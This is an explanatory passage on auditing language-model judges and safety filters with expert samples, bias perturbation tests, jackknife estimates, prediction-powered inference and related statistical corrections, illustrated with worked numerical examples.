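A test set can also contain fewer expert judgments than it seems to. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which tests language models as judges of code quality, experts scored 15 of the 54 test items, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. The paper says that its agreement figures mostly measure agreement with this model. All the models in the study came from one family, so they may agree partly because they share biases.

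### An audit, step by step

Here is one way to check a model that is already in use:

1. **Draw cases at random** from those the model has judged, to form the *audit sample*. Leave out any cases used to train or adjust the model.
2. **Hide the model's answer** from the experts, since seeing it would pull their answers towards it.
3. **Have several experts judge each case** separately, before any discussion.
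4. **Add separate samples** of cases that are rare or where mistakes are costly.
5. **Report errors by kind and direction**, with the number of cases behind each figure.

Using several experts is especially important when the model is used to detect something rare. Suppose 6% of cases are harmful, and each expert mislabels 2% of cases at random. With one expert per case, the recorded share of harmful cases would be 0.98 × 6% + 0.02 × 94%, or about 7.8%, because there are far more harmless cases to mislabel. If three experts vote on each case and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 0.1% of the time, and the recorded share is 6.1%.

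The extra samples are necessary because 500 random cases will usually include no examples of a very rare danger. Builders could find such cases through keyword searches or users' complaints, or ask people to write some. They should keep the results separate from those of the random sample, or weight them by how often each kind of case occurs.

Suppose a filter has judged 100,000 cases and flagged 8% of them, and experts audit 500 at random.

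| | Experts flag | Experts don't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model flags** | 25 | 17 | 42 |
| **Model doesn't flag** | 5 | 453 | 458 |
| **Total** | 30 | 470 | 500 |

The model agrees with the experts on 478 of the 500 cases, or 95.6%, but a filter that never flagged anything would agree on 94%. Cohen's kappa shows the difference more clearly because it corrects for agreement by chance. The model scores 0.67 and the filter scores 0, where 1 is perfect agreement.

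The direction of the errors is more useful to the builder. Scaling the 17 false alarms and five misses up to all the cases gives estimates of about 3,400 wrongly flagged cases and about 1,000 missed harmful cases. The second estimate is based on only five misses, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 330 to 2,300. Reading the 17 false alarms may also show what to fix. If 12 of them are conversations about the news, which Anthropic's nuclear classifier also wrongly flagged, the builder can add such conversations to the training data.

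### Changing one irrelevant feature

An audit shows how often a model differs from the experts but doesn't always show why. Testers can look for the cause by changing something that should not affect the verdict and checking whether the verdict changes. *FairJudge* (2026) varies the order, length, formatting and reasoning style of the answers, and which model appears to have written them. It also uses the altered examples to train a judge to ignore these features.

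Some verdicts would change even if the tester altered nothing. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) therefore runs a second test in which the judge sees the same input twice. If 95% of verdicts stay the same when the input is repeated and 85% stay the same after padding is added, the padding accounts for about 10 percentage points of the changes.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested language models for 12 such biases. The changes swayed GPT-3.5 Turbo 35% of the time, and three stronger models from 2025 between 10% and 12% of the time. A model's average can hide a much higher rate for one bias. OpenAI's o4-mini was swayed 12.3% of the time overall, but 25.5% of the time in the test for racial bias.

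Giving experts the same altered cases as the model helps to show where an error comes from. Suppose padding raises the experts' scores by 8 points. If it also raises the model's scores by 8, the model has probably copied the experts' error. If it raises them by 14, the model has made the error larger. If padding doesn't affect the experts' scores but adds 6 points to the model's, the error comes from the model. The original and altered versions of a case should go to different experts, because someone who sees both will probably guess the purpose of the test.

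The method depends on changing only one thing, so testers should check that the padding has not introduced mistakes.

### Leaving out an expert or a panel

Builders can also estimate how much the results depend on the choice of experts by retraining the model once for each expert, leaving out that expert's labels each time.

| Expert left out | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases that the retrained filter flags | 7.9% | 8.1% | 8.0% | 7.8% | 6.2% |

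Expert E is responsible for almost a quarter of the flags. A standard formula, the jackknife, turns the five results into a standard error:

standard error = √( (k − 1)/k × sum of squared differences from their average )

Here k is the number of experts. The average is 7.6%, the squared differences add up to 2.5, and the standard error is √(0.8 × 2.5), or about 1.4 percentage points. This estimate is rough because there are so few experts, but it suggests that another panel could easily have produced a filter that flagged 6% or 10%.

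We can't tell from the calculation whether E is wrong. E may be unusually strict, or may be the only one of the five who recognises a certain kind of threat. Reading E's reasons and the cases where the original and retrained filters differ would help settle this. Builders should also retrain the model a few times on the full set of labels, since results can vary by chance even when the labels stay the same.

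Leaving out one expert is a weak test if the experts debated first, as they did for the occupational forecast, because a persuasive expert's opinion would remain in the others' labels. Leaving out a whole panel is a better test, but it requires at least two panels that have judged the same kinds of cases separately.

Many existing datasets don't allow this kind of test. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that datasets for training reward models usually record the prompt, the answers and the choice, but often don't reliably identify the rater.

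### Correcting the model's totals

An audit can also correct the model's totals. In the example of the filter, the model flagged 8.0% of all cases, but the audit shows that it flags too many. The experts flagged 30 of the 500 audited cases, or 6.0%, with a standard error of 1.06 percentage points. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two sources:

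estimate = model's average over all cases + average of (expert's answer − model's answer) in the audit sample

If a flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0, the experts' answer is 1 higher than the model's in 5 cases and 1 lower in 17. The average difference is (5 − 17)/500, or −2.4 percentage points, so the estimate is 8.0% − 2.4% = 5.6%.

Its standard error comes from both parts:

√( 0.0434/500 + 0.0736/100,000 ) = 0.0094, or 0.94 points

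The first number is the variance of the differences between the experts' answers and the model's, and the second is the variance of the model's answers. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 500 audited cases. The 95% confidence interval is 3.8% to 7.4%, which excludes the model's figure of 8%.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) explains that bad predictions make this estimate less precise but do not bias it.

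Adding the model to the experts' labels lowers the standard error only slightly, from 1.06 to 0.94 points. The builder would get about the same precision by auditing 640 cases without the model. The gain is small because the model and the experts disagree on 22 cases, not many fewer than the 30 that the experts flag. With only four disagreements, two in each direction, the standard error would fall to about 0.4 points. With 40 disagreements, the combined estimate would be less precise than the experts' labels alone.

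*PPI++* (2023) improves the method by adjusting how much the model's answers count:

estimate = experts' average + λ × (model's average over all cases − model's average in the audit sample)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the model, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. Here the best value is about 0.58. The experts agree with only about 60% of the model's flags, so each flag should get less than full weight. The estimate becomes 6.0% + 0.58 × (8.0% − 8.4%), or 5.8%, and the standard error falls to 0.78 percentage points, about what 930 expert judgments alone would give.

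*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a model judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, no method of correcting its judgments can cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half. The paper also found that the savings in practice were even smaller.

### When the correction fails

These methods require the audited cases to be a fair sample of the rest. If experts skip the cases they find hardest, the average difference between their judgments and the model's on the audited cases no longer applies to all cases. Song and colleagues show that when the chance of a label being missing depended on what the label would have been, every method they tested was biased, and so was using only the experts' labels.

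The model must also not be trained on the audited cases, or its errors on them will look too small. Song and colleagues show this with a model that predicts house prices from satellite images. When they used the same houses to train and correct the model, the confidence intervals were too narrow.

When labels are too scarce to set some aside, builders can use *cross-prediction*, which Zrnic and Candès describe in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). For example, builders might divide 500 labelled cases into five groups of 100 and train five models, each on four of the groups. They then compare each model's predictions with the experts' labels on the group left out of its training. Every label helps both to train a model and to correct one, and Zrnic and Candès find this more precise than splitting the labels between the two purposes.

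*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead uses the model's error rates. A simple version of this approach can use the same audit, in which the model flagged 25 of the 30 cases that experts flagged (83.3%) and wrongly flagged 17 of the other 470 (3.6%). If experts would flag a share x of all cases, the model should flag a share 0.833x + 0.036(1 − x). Setting this equal to the model's overall flag rate of 8% gives x = 5.5%, close to the other estimates.

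Builders could reuse these error rates next month if harmful cases became more common. But the rates might also change, for instance if a new kind of threat appeared that the model rarely catches. The paper offers a version that lets the error rates differ between groups of cases.

### Design-based supervised learning

Social scientists often want to measure trends as well as totals. For example, they might have a language model label a million posts as hostile or not, and then study whether hostility rises before elections. If the model makes more mistakes around elections, the labels could show a trend that does not exist.

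*Design-based supervised learning* corrects the labels before the analysis. For each case that the experts judged, it replaces the model's label with

corrected label = model's label + (expert's label − model's label) / chance that the case was chosen for the audit

The other cases keep the model's label. In the filter example, each case had a 0.5% chance of selection (500 in 100,000). A false alarm in the audit therefore gets the value 1 + (0 − 1)/0.005 = −199, and a miss gets 0 + 1/0.005 = 200. These values add up correctly, though they look absurd for a single case. Subtracting 17 × 200 for the false alarms from the 8,000 flags and adding 5 × 200 for the misses gives 5,600, or 5.6% of all cases, the same as with prediction-powered inference.

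Researchers can use the corrected labels in a regression. They can also vary the chance that a case is audited, for example by auditing 3% of the cases that the model flags and 0.3% of the others. That would take about 516 expert judgments and, at the error rates found in this audit, reduce the standard error to about 0.63 points. As with the weights for actively chosen labels, every case needs a known chance of selection above zero.

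Researchers can plan the size of an audit in advance. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with software for such calculations.

### Applying the correction during training

Correcting a total doesn't change the model, so it will make the same mistakes on new cases. In *ABC-Align*, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply a similar correction while a model is learning. They assume that people have labelled a few cases and that another model, the teacher, can label as many as needed.

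For each training step, ABC-Align computes three possible steps from different batches of labels and combines them:

step = a × (step from human labels) + b × (step from the teacher's labels on new cases) + (1 − a − b) × (step from the teacher's labels on the human-labelled cases)

With a = 1, this is prediction-powered inference applied to training, and the teacher's bias cancels out on average. But the steps then depend heavily on a few human labels, so they contain a lot of random error. A lower value of a reduces the random error and lets through a share 1 − a of the teacher's bias. When the teacher has labelled a very large number of cases, the value that makes the total error smallest is

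a = B² / (B² + S/n)

Here B is the size of the teacher's bias, n is the number of human labels in the batch, and S is the variance in the human labels' effect that the teacher's labels can't predict. Suppose B² is 0.01 and S is 1. With 50 human labels, a is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.02), or about 0.33, so two thirds of the teacher's bias remains in each step. With 500 labels, a is about 0.83, and a sixth of the bias remains. ABC-Align estimates suitable values of a and b during training.

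The researchers tested the method by training reward models on about 80,000 comparisons. In one experiment, they kept the human labels for 5% of the comparisons and took the other labels from models that were biased towards certain styles of answer, such as long ones. The table shows how often each reward model chose the answer that people preferred.

| Teacher's agreement with people | Human labels only | Human and teacher labels pooled | Correction with a = 1 | ABC-Align |
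|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align did best with every teacher and also when the researchers trained a chatbot directly on comparisons. In the chatbot test, it reached 72% accuracy with 5% human labels, while training on 30% human labels alone reached 68%.

Some of the results are puzzling, however. The teacher in the last row has random weights and agrees with people no more often than a coin flip would, so its labels should add nothing. Yet ABC-Align gained 5 points over human labels alone, which suggests that part of its advantage doesn't come from the teacher's knowledge. The paper also reports 77% accuracy with 1% human labels and a teacher that is wrong 20% of the time, but only about 68% in a separate test that should be easier, with 5% human labels and a teacher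 that is wrong 10% of the time.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show how much of the teacher's preference for style remained. ABC-Align accepts some bias in exchange for less random error. That trade is reasonable if people use the reward model only to compare ordinary answers, but it is riskier if developers train a chatbot intensively to score well on it, because that training can magnify a small bias.

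### Errors that the auditors share

All of these methods treat the experts' answers as correct. If the experts in the audit have the same blind spot as those who supplied the training labels, the model will appear to be right when it copies their mistake.

Suppose that 2% of the 100,000 cases are threats in slang that none of the experts understand. The true share of harmful cases is then about 7.6%, while the audit estimates 5.6%. Auditing 10,000 cases instead of 500 would narrow the confidence interval to 5.2–6.0%, which makes the wrong estimate look more certain. If the model has learned the slang elsewhere, the audit will count its correct flags as false alarms.

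Experts can look again at the cases where they and the model disagreed, without being told which answer came from the model. The builder should mix in some cases where they agreed, so that the experts don't assume every case contains a mistake. The review may show that the model was right about some of the 17 false alarms, but it will not find threats that both the model and the experts missed.

An outside panel, made up of people with different training or experience, may notice what the usual experts overlook. It could include people who use the slang for the filter, or nurses, patients or doctors from another country for a medical chatbot. If both panels judge the same 500 cases and the outside panel flags nine more, all in slang, the builder has found a likely blind spot. If the panels agree, they may still share an assumption, especially if they trained at similar institutions or follow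 the same guidelines. An outside panel can also help check for effects of working conditions if its members have a different employer and schedule.

Later outcomes sometimes show whether a judgment was right. Patients' reports of pain revealed information in X-rays that radiologists' grades had missed, and employment figures will eventually test the occupational forecasts. But outcomes can take years, and some are never observed. When a filter blocks a request, for example, nobody learns what the user would have done with the answer. Checking only the requests the filter let through would reveal some of the harmful requests it missed, but none of the harmless requests it blocked.

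**Cases with known answers.** A builder can take correct medical answers, change the dose in 40 of them, and mix them into the experts' ordinary work. Suppose three doctors each miss 12 of the 40 wrong doses, or 30%. If their errors are independent, all three should miss the same dose about 3% of the time (0.3³), or about once in 40. If all three miss the same 12, they share a blind spot, and adding more doctors like them will not help.

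Altered cases reveal only the kinds of error that the builder thought to include, and those errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Some questions, such as whether a joke is offensive, have no known answer or later outcome to check against. An outside panel can still show whose standards the model follows, which is worth knowing before the model applies them to everyone.
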